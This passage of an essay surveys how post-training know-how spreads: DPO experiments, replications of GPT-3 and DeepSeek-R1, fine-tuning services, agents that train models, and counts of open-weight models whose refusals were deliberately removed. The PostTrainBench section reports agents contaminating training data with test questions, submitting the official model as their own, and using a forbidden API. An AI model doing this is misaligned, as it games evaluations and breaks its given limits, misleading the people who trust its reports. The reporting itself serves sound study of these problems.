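Training the larger model to imitate either small model made it worse, but training it to prefer one small model's answers to the other's made it better than both. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more like its examples, whereas DPO can teach it how a better answer differs from a worse one, and the model can extend that difference beyond the better answer.

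A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows this more plainly. Their model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. When they used DPO to train the model to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. With the preference reversed, the average fell to 1.1. DPO had taught the model that more headings were better, but the pairs didn't set an upper limit.

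Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. Suppose one weak teacher has a cosine of 0.3 and a weaker one has 0.1. Subtracting the second direction from the first leaves a component of 0.2 along the correct direction, which can help a student whose cosine is already 0.8. The proof requires that training stops in time and that the teachers' errors do not reinforce the student's, which is likely in a space with many dimensions.

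The practical result was a way to make preference data with far less computation. The Tülu 3 model averaged 63.4 on 11 tests when trained to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, against 63.0 with the original preference data. Generating the preferred answers took about 6 per cent of the original computation. Nobody had to judge the answers, because the larger model's answer always counted as the better one. GPT-4o's judgments matched that rule 80.5 per cent of the time. The rule let a beginner do part of what had required an experienced trainer's sense of what makes good preference data.

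The rule has limits. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers brought larger gains until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse, although their chosen answers came from the strongest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and their rejected answers from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, as in the example with log-ratios of −8 and −13. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid answers that were better than its own. They leave open what a pair needs besides a gap in quality.

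### Moving the idea into Olmo 3

Ai2 used the finding in Olmo 3, a family of models it released in late 2025. According to Geng and Lambert, the team fixed its DPO stage by including weak models in the pool that supplied answers, using the worst answer as the rejected one, and adding pairs based on model size. In those pairs, the chosen answer came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion.

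This reversed some earlier advice. Zephyr's developers had picked the rejected answer at random from the three that scored below the best, to add variety and make the task harder. Around the time of Tülu 3, researchers had also found that some answers should come from the model being trained. Lambert says that Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 developers, another experienced team, arrived at the same pairing of Qwen models independently and at about the same time.

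In slides from July 2026, Geng and Lambert listed what had gone wrong in turning the research into a finished model. Some problems came from details of the data that nobody had studied. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, presumably because the training data included answers from those models. The effect of mixing different kinds of prompts puzzled Geng and Lambert, whose entire comment on it is "wtf". Models also did better on tests for invented facts, yet seemed to the team to invent more of them. Geng and Lambert appear to blame length bias, a tendency for training or tests to favour longer answers.

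DPO was only one stage of a larger project, which caused another difficulty. One supervised model scored lower than another but was much better after DPO. If one group had picked the best-scoring supervised model and handed it to the next group, it would have discarded the model that worked better in the end. Academic papers usually study DPO alone, from a fixed starting model, so this problem would not have come up in that work.

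Other faults appeared only at large scale. To fix them, Geng and Lambert report, the team had to change settings for communication between processors, the way DeepSpeed divided the model across processors, and details of how the program computed the model's outputs.

### Unpublished facts or skill

Most of these troubles can be described in a sentence, which might suggest that developers lacked only certain unpublished facts. A developer who knows that a model may call itself ChatGPT can search the data for such names. Zephyr's developers similarly filtered out answers that began "I don't have personal experiences" to questions such as how to clean a car. "Compare supervised models after DPO, not before" is also a complete instruction. Following it takes more computing power, since the team has to run DPO on every candidate, but no special feel for the work.

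Olmo 3 is a good test of this reply because Ai2 released the preference data, Dolci Pref, with the model. Anyone who wants to repeat the DPO stage can download pairs in which Ai2 has already mixed the prompts and picked the rejected answers. They do not need to know why the mixture works, and the people who made it may not know either. The reply seems mostly right for repeating Olmo 3, since the data contain the results of decisions that the team could not fully explain.

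The reply is weaker for someone building a different model. The best mixture of prompts may change with the base model, and the puzzled remark on the slides suggests there was no rule to publish. Somebody also had to notice that the better test scores on invented facts seemed wrong before anyone could look for a cause. That person relied on a sense of how a good model answers, which no existing test had captured.

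The hardest skill to pass on in writing is fixing the faults that appear at scale. Ai2 can publish the settings that finally worked on its machines, but another cluster will probably have different faults. Readers can learn from Geng and Lambert's list where to look, but not what to change. An engineer who has traced several such faults will probably find the next one sooner, and tracing them is the part of the work most like the laser builders' skill.

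DPO is the easiest method to learn from documents, but Lambert does not expect it to produce the best models. He regards it as a way to get a good model, and thinks it helps most in recipes like Olmo's, which draw on data from many other models. He thinks most laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that are harder to run but can produce better models.

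## Reproducing GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1: money, people and copied outputs

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a text predictor with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 but did not release the weights. A rival that wanted its own GPT-3 therefore had to train one from scratch, whereas the teams that reproduced RLHF or worked with DPO could start from someone else's base model. This case shows what a team needs when it has the paper but not the weights.

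### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came out after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its makers trained it from scratch with the same architecture and its test scores came within 2 per cent of the original's. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3, without success.

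DeepMind already had the engineers, the data and the computers. Cottier thinks it and Google lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful, and that making models larger would improve them so predictably. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, recalled that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". The most valuable part of the paper for the best-equipped rivals was apparently its result, much as later bomb programmes gained from knowing that a bomb was possible.

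Other teams faced more obstacles. Cottier ranks access to computing power first and expertise second. Data and ideas were not serious obstacles, because data cost much less and most of the ideas became public. His estimates for the original and the replication follow.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
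| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates are uncertain (the $49 million could be anything from $15 million to $130 million), but the final run clearly became much cheaper. Part of the drop came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Cottier also thinks published insights and free software made the technical work easier. Meta, for example, built on code Nvidia had released for training large models.

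Both projects used roughly three-quarters of their computing on something other than the final run. Meta's project took about 78 days, including 33 days of training, so most of the 23-month delay had passed before Meta began. The delay is therefore poor evidence that the skill was hard to acquire.

### Buying experience with computing power

Cottier also estimated how far money could replace skill. Replicating GPT-3 with about $2 million of computing would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had in 2022. With about $10 million, a team would have needed only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training models of at least a billion parameters.

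OPT's final run shows why the difference is so large. If one full run costs $1.7 million, a team with $2 million has only $300,000 left for everything that goes wrong, so almost every decision has to be right the first time. A team with $10 million could ruin four full runs, complete a fifth, and still have $1.5 million for small trials. On this view, an expert is worth roughly what the failures they prevent would have cost.

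Cottier's estimates of the two budgets overlap, at $0.5 million to $5 million for the smaller and $3 million to $30 million for the larger. The comparison also does not separate skill from hardware ownership, because a laboratory with its own cluster pays less for each hour of computing than a team that rents. Even the richer team needed a few people who had done similar work before.

Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university group, very small company or independent collective had produced a model like GPT-3 on its own in the two years after the GPT-3 paper. Such groups usually lacked both money and experienced staff, so it is impossible to tell from this which shortage mattered more.

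### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown with its o1 models that this greatly improved results in mathematics and programming, but had not explained how it trained them.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, of an earlier version called R1-Zero and of six smaller models, and described its method in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model. A program rewarded the model for giving a correct final answer and for separating its working from that answer. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, but its working was hard to read and mixed several languages.

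R1 therefore had a longer training in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were correct answers written by the model from stage 2.
4. More reinforcement learning, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as checks for correct answers.

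Verma finds the same alternation in the reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so the outline at least seems to have become common knowledge.

Even an outline can lose accuracy when people repeat it. DeepSeek's paper says that stage 3 went back to the original base model and trained it on the new examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, says that stage 3 continued from the stage 2 model. A reader who followed the survey would start the largest round of fine-tuning from the wrong model and get no error message.

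DeepSeek also described two failed approaches, rewarding each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of partial answers. This information could save a rival months, though DeepSeek warned that the approaches might still work for someone else.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) points out that DeepSeek did not release its training data or the configuration of its training stages. Hugging Face's *Open R1* project set out to build these "missing pieces" in public.

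DeepSeek disclosed some of them in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*. One referee was Lewis Tunstall, lead author of the Zephyr paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added technical details in response to the referees. The expanded paper gives the number of answers per question, the batch sizes and the number of training problems of each kind.

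It also explains a result that could easily have misled other teams. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than its relative GRPO when a setting called λ was 0.95, the default in most public code. With λ at 1.0, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO. This was concealed knowledge in the narrow sense, since DeepSeek could write it down in a few lines once it had a reason to.

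The data remain private. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* compares this to describing a chemical experiment without naming the reagents.

The expanded paper also put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on the base model. The $294,000 covers 147,000 hours of GPU time at $2 an hour, for R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data. It excludes the earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and the two failed approaches. If DeepSeek's experiments cost as much relative to its final training runs as OpenAI's or Meta's did, the full cost was several times higher.

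### From 30 points to 50

DeepSeek had also tried its reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. Outsiders could download the same base model and try to match that score, and a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University did so. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DAPO* that their first run, which used GRPO as published, scored only 30.

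GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and then compares them. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. Each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

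If all 16 answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This happened with more and more questions as the model improved. Yu and colleagues therefore kept drawing new questions until every one in the batch had both right and wrong answers, a method they call dynamic sampling.

Another problem came from the safeguard against large steps that GRPO shares with PPO. It stops increasing a token's probability after a rise of 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is not restricted, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Rare tokens could hardly become more likely, and the model soon wrote nearly identical answers. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 per cent and kept the lower limit unchanged.

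They also changed how the program treated answers that ran past the maximum length, which it had penalized even when the reasoning was sound. The team first left such answers out of the loss, and later added a penalty that grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. OpenAI's fixed penalty of −1 for unfinished answers had worked well for short summaries, but a similar rule did harm here. Finally, the team gave every token equal weight in the loss, so that long answers counted for more.

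| Version of the training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| Leaving overlong answers out of the loss | 36 |
| Higher upper limit on probability increases | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for length | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own result | 47 |

Each row of the team's table includes the changes from the rows above it, so it does not show what dynamic sampling would have added by itself. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. The team averaged the results of 32 attempts at each problem, which makes the scores steadier, but a gain of 1 or 2 points could still be due to chance in a particular training run. The rise from 30 to 50 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

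Yu and colleagues on the DAPO team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper. Their result makes this plausible, but their way of reaching the score may not have been DeepSeek's. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had sampled 16 answers per question and split each round of 8,192 answers into 16 batches. The DAPO team had already used the same numbers in March, so a poor choice of batch size probably hadn't held back its first run. DeepSeek kept the KL penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, whereas the DAPO team removed the penalty. Either choice lets the model move a long way from where it began.

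The team then published its algorithm, its training code and a set of 17,000 mathematics problems. It had rewritten the problems so that every answer was a whole number, because programs often misread answers written as formulas. The next group could therefore start with working code that had already produced a score of 50 points.

### Recipes for larger runs

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tried to make the outcome of a long training run predictable. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods and combined their findings in a recipe called ScaleRL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the results from the first half of that run closely matched the second half.

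Deciding whether to continue a run used to depend largely on an experienced person's judgement. Anyone can now get a prediction by fitting a curve, but they still have to pay for the first half of the run before getting it. The study is free to read, but at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour the whole of it would have cost about $800,000, nearly three times the reported cost of training R1.

Some of the details that made DAPO work may not matter elsewhere. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a trillion-parameter model and found that complicated algorithms were "often unnecessary". Its first stage kept the KL penalty that Yu and colleagues had removed. In its second stage, it switched from weighting every token equally back to weighting every answer equally, to keep training stable. Yu and colleagues had made the opposite change and reported that it improved stability. Both recipes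 worked, and the two papers don't give a newcomer a rule for choosing between them.

### What experienced people add

The DAPO team had more expertise than ordinary readers. Five members had helped write verl, the free software they built their system on. Five others had just published a study of why PPO breaks down when a model writes long chains of reasoning. The team thanks only colleagues at ByteDance, so there is no sign that anyone from DeepSeek helped. They seem to have closed the gap with a public outline and target, and skills they already had.

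Those skills probably mattered most in diagnosing problems. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can grow during training and lead to quite different results, and that a well-reasoned change often does not have the expected effect. Reward on the training problems often had little to do with accuracy on new ones, so the team also watched the length of the answers and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They found that a slow rise in entropy was a good sign, while very high entropy often came with gibberish. The advice is useful, but someone who has watched only one run will find it hard to tell a healthy rise from the start of a harmful one.

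An engineer who changes employers can bring both facts, such as the settings of a particular model, and skills, such as recognizing a failing run. A company can forbid a departing employee to disclose the facts but can hardly forbid them to use the skills. Hiring may therefore spread general skill even where everyone keeps the former employer's secrets. This effect is hard to measure. For example, the GPT-3 paper appeared within a year of Irving's arrival at DeepMind, and the paper and his arrival may both have encouraged the same project.

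### Copying the answers instead of the method

Distillation let other teams obtain much of R1's ability without solving the problems that had occupied the DAPO team. When DeepSeek compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored 47 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6 after supervised fine-tuning alone on the 800,000 examples from stage 3.

DeepSeek did not publish those examples, but it had released R1, so other teams could generate their own. They collected questions, had R1 answer them and trained models on the answers. Zhang and colleagues list the results, shown here beside the two attempts with reinforcement learning.

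| Training | Starting model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B base | 47.0 |
| DAPO's reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B base | 50 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | Qwen2.5-32B base | 72.6 |
| AM project, 1.4 million examples | Qwen2.5-32B base | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 project, about 79,000 examples | Qwen2.5-32B chat model | 73.0 |
| LIMO project, 817 examples | Qwen2.5-32B chat model | 57.1 |

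Outsiders matched DeepSeek's distilled model within about a hundred days of R1's release. Some of the scores may be too high, because only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mention removing test problems from the training data. LIMO also took some of its solutions from human experts and other models. But the gap between the two methods is large, at more than 20 points, and it also appears in DeepSeek's own figures.

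The copiers still had to find hard and varied questions and discard wrong answers, and a crude check could waste much of the material. The company Bespoke Labs kept only 25 per cent of its examples when a fixed rule compared the answers, but 73 per cent when a small OpenAI model checked them. Hugging Face found that 94,000 of its problems made better training data than its full set of 220,000, possibly because the rest were too easy. The teams could explain these lessons about sorting data in a paragraph.

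A team that works this way does not learn how to make the teacher. R1 scored 79.8, higher than any of the 32-billion-parameter students in the table. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A company that wants to lead the field has to acquire the skill as well, though the copy may be enough for someone who only wants a capable model.

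This is why R1's origin was disputed. In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. DeepSeek accepted that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. Tunstall could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe was good enough to work without copying.

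Tunstall's argument shows that DeepSeek had no need to copy, but it may still have done so. The replications also started from base models that had probably been trained on AI-written text from the web, so they cannot rule out indirect copying. Only the training data could show whether DeepSeek copied, and outsiders do not have access to it.

DeepSeek cannot stop others from copying R1 in this way, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can have R1 write millions of answers in private.

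### What a lag between open and closed models measures

People often measure the spread of AI by how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This lag was much longer for GPT-3 than for o1. OPT-175B came 23 months after GPT-3, and at first only approved researchers could download the full model. In November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that nobody could freely download a clearly better model. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

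Even that shorter lag depends on the test. On AIME 2024, R1 had caught up within weeks, scoring 79.8 against 79.2 for the December 2024 version of o1. It was still well behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where it scored 30.1 against o1's 47.0.

Neither lag measures how long it takes to learn a skill. Cottier found nine models like GPT-3 that developers had trained before OPT-175B, none with widely available weights. Several companies could evidently do the work long before the public had a model to download, so the lag largely measured their willingness to release one.

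The starting date is uncertain too. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. If GPT-3 was ready four months before its paper came out, DeepMind's lag grows from 7 months to 11. The lag also depends on money and hardware, including limits on the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Distillation can shorten the lag even for a team that has learned very little about training a leading model.

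A fairer test of skill would give two teams the same base model, similar resources and the same goal. The closest example here is the work on Qwen2.5-32B, although outsiders can't compare the companies' spending. An expert team that had DeepSeek's paper but not its settings started 17 points behind DeepSeek, and published a better result less than two months after R1 came out.

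## Fine-tuning services and AI agents that train models

The DAPO team could close its gap with DeepSeek because its members had already built training software and studied how training fails. A group without such people can now pay a company to do part of that work. It can also give the job to an AI agent, a language model that writes code, runs it and decides what to try next. Either way, the group may learn very little, but that may not matter if it only wants a good model.

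### What a fine-tuning service takes over

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells a training service called Tinker. Customers bring the data, choose the loss function, write the training loop and evaluate the result. For reinforcement learning, they also supply the environment, meaning the tasks and the program that scores the model's attempts. The company runs the computation on its own GPUs, splits large models across them and handles hardware failures.

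The customer's script runs on an ordinary processor and needs only a few commands. One sends a batch of data and computes the gradients, another uses them to update the weights, a third gets sample text from the model, and a fourth saves the current state. The customer can switch from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to a Qwen model with 235 billion by changing one string in the script.

Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*. LoRA leaves each of the model's original weight matrices W alone and learns a small correction to it:

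W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many.

Providers of fine-tuning services handle the faults that appear only at large scale, like those Geng and Lambert encountered. The skill of tracing these faults is hard to teach in writing, but providers can easily sell the use of it, because their engineers can fix a fault once on their own cluster for every customer.

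Other decisions stay with the customer. Thinking Machines warns that Tinker is "not a magic black box", and according to the Virginia course, users still set the learning rate and batch size, choose what goes into each batch and decide when to evaluate. A customer who mistakenly includes the prompt in the loss will get a bad model even if the provider's machines work correctly. Providers can take over some of these details too. Baseten, which sells a service with nearly the same commands as Tinker, has a ready-made function for attaching a reference model's log-probabilities, which DPO needs. But no provider can know what the customer considers a good answer unless the customer supplies examples, judgements or a test.

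### Agents with ten hours and one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do nearly everything that Tinker leaves to the customer. Each agent got an open base model of up to 4 billion parameters, a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access, one H100 GPU and 10 hours. The agent had to find its own data, write the code and choose the settings. It was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model checked each run for cheating, and a run that failed the check got the untrained model's score.

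Four base models and seven tests made 28 tasks. The overall score is an average in which each test has the weight

w = 1 / (official score − base score)

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's developer had post-trained. Official post-training raised scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest by 27.5 points. It raised scores on function calling, which means writing correctly formatted commands for other programs, by 83.5 points. A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much.

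In March 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the untrained models and 51.1 for the official ones. The same base models scored 18.1 without training when the prompt contained a few worked examples, so much of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily in this way, but thought approaching 50 would take harder methods.

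In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to keep out test questions and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with 38 per cent done, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished. When the evaluation program reported a missing file, the agent worked out that Gemma needed it because the model also handles images, and downloaded it. The final version solved 37.3 per cent of the problems in a 150-problem check. The model calls cost $4.62, and ten hours on the GPU would cost up to about $30.

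An experienced trainer would probably have estimated the running time before starting. The agent still recovered from both problems without help, but both came with an error message. The run is therefore little evidence of how agents would handle the silent mistakes that trouble human trainers.

The benchmark is also a weak test of training on human preferences, because the agents nearly always chose supervised fine-tuning. Some Claude models added GRPO as a second stage, but only one run tried DPO and none used PPO. In creative writing, where another language model judged the answers, no agent averaged more than 10.2, compared with 70.2 for the official models. The short time limit explains part of the gap, since official post-training can take thousands of GPU hours.

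Agents beat the models' developers on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, raised Gemma's function-calling score to 89, while Google's version scored 67. However, the agent only had to optimize for one test, while Google was training a general assistant.

### Cheating for a better score

Rank and colleagues' audit of the newer agents raised 23 flags for suspected cheating across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. It copied test problems into its training data, in one case changing only the function names by adding a suffix. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's official model as its own work.

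About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use OpenAI's paid API to write training data. At about the seventh hour, after several attempts had produced garbled text, it used the API to do so. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

These runs matter for anyone who hopes an agent can replace experience. An agent that trains on the test questions raises the score without making the model better at the job, and a customer who looks only at the score will be satisfied. To catch this, the customer needs either new test questions or enough sense of how a good model behaves to suspect the score. The Olmo 3 team needed the same sense to doubt its models' better scores on invented facts.

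### Scores in November 2026

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. The table compares two of these agents with Alibaba's official version.

| Test | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 |
| Programming | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 |
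| Creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| Health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| Contest mathematics | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 |

The untrained model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79 per cent of the gap to the official version. The best agent in March had closed 36 per cent. The comparison is rough because the March figure is an average over four base models, and individual scores in March varied a lot from run to run, especially in function calling. But a score of 36.5 is higher than Rank and colleagues expected from better formatting alone, and Opus 4.8's result in creative writing is far above any March agent's average.

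Other researchers have tried to improve the agents by organizing their work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems. AutoTrainess gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping logs. DataMaster stores evidence from earlier attempts so the agent can reuse it. Both systems serve roughly the same purpose as the PPO checklists written for people.

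### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published figures on how its own staff use agents, covering a much wider range of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and a second report with the same main title followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main November estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help.

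| Delegated task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the rates would rise even if the agents had not improved.

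The gap between 79 and 25 per cent is surprising if one expects agents to do best at what people have written down most fully. Code is among the most explicit forms of knowledge, whereas recognizing a failing run seemed to take a skill that trainers develop over many runs. The high figure for monitoring suggests that agents have absorbed at least some of that skill. Monitoring may also often be easy, because the agent can watch a log for known signs and only has to report what it finds. Serving code has to work, usually fast and on particular hardware, and a mistake in any part can ruin it. The rates alone are not enough to separate these explanations, because the tasks may have differed in length and difficulty.

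OpenAI's September report contains more direct evidence about tacit knowledge. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Researchers who used to ask an experienced colleague, as the laser builders did, now often ask an agent instead.

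The evidence is partly anecdotal, and OpenAI sells the agents it is describing. Its agents can presumably read the company's code and logs. They may have replaced the helpful colleague because they could quickly read the right files, in which case an outsider with the same agent but without those files would get less help.

### Whether models carry tacit knowledge

On one reading of these results, language models have picked up much of the relational knowledge of people who train models, and now pass it on to anyone who asks. Engineers have left more fixes in forums, bug reports and code comments than any person could read, but a model trained on them can often produce the right one. An agent with access to a user's files can also get around mismatched salience by finding a mistake that the user would never have thought to mention.

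RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks and records what agents do on them, so that developers can train a model to do post-training. The records can include the mistakes and fixes that papers usually leave out. The model's weights would then contain some of what people learn from practice, and anyone with the weights could copy them.

The other reading is that agents do well when somebody gives them a score to raise, but lack judgement about what to measure. In the AI newsletter issue *ImportAI 449*, Clark discusses PostTrainBench as a test of whether agents can do technical work "given a clear objective". Somebody else has already chosen that objective, and choosing it is often the hardest part of training a model on preferences. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's own researchers criticized the agents' research judgement, complained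 of "AI slop", and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A plan can be short, so a small share of the text may still contain much of the thinking, and researchers may keep doing the planning themselves because they enjoy it. Agents also seem to be becoming less limited. The same researchers said that OpenAI's agents had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

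The first reading seems right about much of the engineering. Agents can now find data, write and repair a training program, and bring a small model's scores on a chosen set of tests most of the way to those of its official version, which used to require someone with experience. The second reading seems right, for now, about deciding what a good general assistant should be like. It offers little reassurance about goals that are easy to check, such as whether a model still refuses a request.

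None of these studies shows how much of an agent's skill comes from the model and how much from the pages and files it reads while working. A better test would use a training method whose paper left out details that nobody had published when the model was trained, as with DeepSeek's settings in early 2025. It would give the agent the paper and the target but no internet access, and compare its progress with an expert team's.

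### Who can refuse the work

A fine-tuning service can refuse customers. Tinker's users send their training data to Thinking Machines' GPUs, so the company could inspect the data, test the resulting model and close an account. But harmful training data may not look harmful, and a service has less control once a customer downloads the trained checkpoint, as Baseten allows.

A developer can also refuse requests when its agent runs on its own servers, but nobody can do this when a user runs an open-weight agent on private hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 30.3 in *TrainExplorer*, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot has released the weights of several of its models, so people outside the large companies will probably be able to run agents this capable privately, if they cannot already.

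They would still need hardware, and a leading agent requires far more of it than the small models in PostTrainBench. A firm that rents out hardware could refuse a customer it distrusted, but it would not normally see what the agent was doing on its machines.

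## Removing safety training from open-weight models

People who want a model that will not refuse them can download one that somebody else has altered, so they rarely need to train one, hire a service or run an agent. Researchers showed from 2023 onwards that small amounts of further training could undo a model's refusals, and more than a thousand accounts have since published models altered to stop refusing.

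### How many altered models exist, and who makes them

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the firm 10a Labs, gives one of the fullest counts of models whose makers deliberately weakened their refusals. The team searched Hugging Face's public site for releases between January 2024 and early March 2026. They found 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because a language model sorted the 17,727 candidates and nobody checked its work by hand. The count also leaves out models on other hosting sites and models that people keep private.

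Two other counts are of the same order of magnitude. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models. The search terms included "roleplay", which may have caught some models altered for other reasons. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024. All these figures count repositories, and one altered model can appear in many of them, so there are fewer distinct models.

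Garcia and colleagues identified at least 1,055 makers. Of these, 61 per cent had published only one altered model, while 22 accounts had produced 31 per cent of the originals. The people who repackage the models are mostly a different group, and only 24 per cent of makers also repackage models. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the repackaged copies.

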